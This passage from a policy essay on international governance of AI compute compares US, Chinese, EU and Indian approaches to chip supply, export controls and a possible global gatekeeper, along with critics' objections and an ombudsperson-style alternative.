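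But the talks are private and closed to anyone else, and even their results can be hard to confirm. The US Treasury Secretary said after the November summit that both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, found no written statement that included this. A university could hardly rely on such an agreement in a dispute with a licensing officer.

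### Supplier states and the alternative of building at home

The United States opposes a world authority. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN in September 2025 that Washington rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the United States voted against the members of the scientific panel and lost by 117 votes to 2. The administration prefers arrangements it leads, including a programme to promote exports of complete American AI systems. In December 2025 Japan, South Korea and other partners joined its Pax Silica declaration on secure supply chains for chips and AI. Pax Silica includes many of the members O'Keefe wanted but does not make access depend on safety regulation.

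China supports a larger international role. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and warned against AI becoming an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. China's draft export controls of October 2026 would leave decisions about who may use Chinese technology with its own commerce ministry, so three months of talks about those decisions would test its support for a larger international role.

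Many other governments would rather own the supercomputers themselves. The EU already has 19 "AI factories", supercomputing centres for researchers and start-ups, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules*. In a draft regulation, the Council of the EU (2025) concedes that even the best of these, with up to 25,000 advanced chips, can develop only "middle-range" models. The planned gigafactories would have more than 100,000 chips each, and EuroHPC JU calls them essential for Europe's "strategic autonomy".

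Owning a data centre protects a country from a cloud provider's decision, but it does not guarantee that the country can buy more chips. India's technology ministry acknowledges that the chips in its scheme are "primarily manufactured in one country", so a licensing decision abroad could stop the scheme from growing. The EU would have the same weakness if it filled its gigafactories with Nvidia's products.

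To be truly self-sufficient, a country must also make its own chips, which only China is attempting on a large scale. ICLE, an American research centre on law and economics, reports that sceptics such as the analyst Dylan Patel argue that export controls speed up China's effort. If they are right, each refusal makes future ones less effective, because the refused country develops another supplier. O'Keefe accepts that Chips for Peace would be much weaker if China built an independent industry and did not join.

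### Objections to any central gatekeeper

Some critics would object to a world authority even if every supplier obeyed it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that keeping powerful AI in a few hands concentrates power and creates single points of failure. They would rather make society more resilient to misuse. Their objection is convincing for ordinary software and most uses of AI in hospitals and universities, but less convincing for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because society may not be able to recover from an attack.

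A global body would also prevent refused customers from going elsewhere, the option that has helped them most often. The security researcher whom OpenAI rejected got into Anthropic's programme, and India got uranium from France when the United States stopped supplying it. If a single authority had made these decisions, they would have had nowhere else to go, even if the refusal was a mistake.

The critics' objection applies to a body that can refuse or withdraw access. It is much weaker against one that can only ask a supplier to reconsider a refusal, as the UN Ombudsperson does for people on the sanctions list. Such a body could send BIS the Malaysian university's evidence about its partner's old address and publish whether BIS replied. BIS could still ignore the evidence, but it could no longer claim to be unaware of the mistake.
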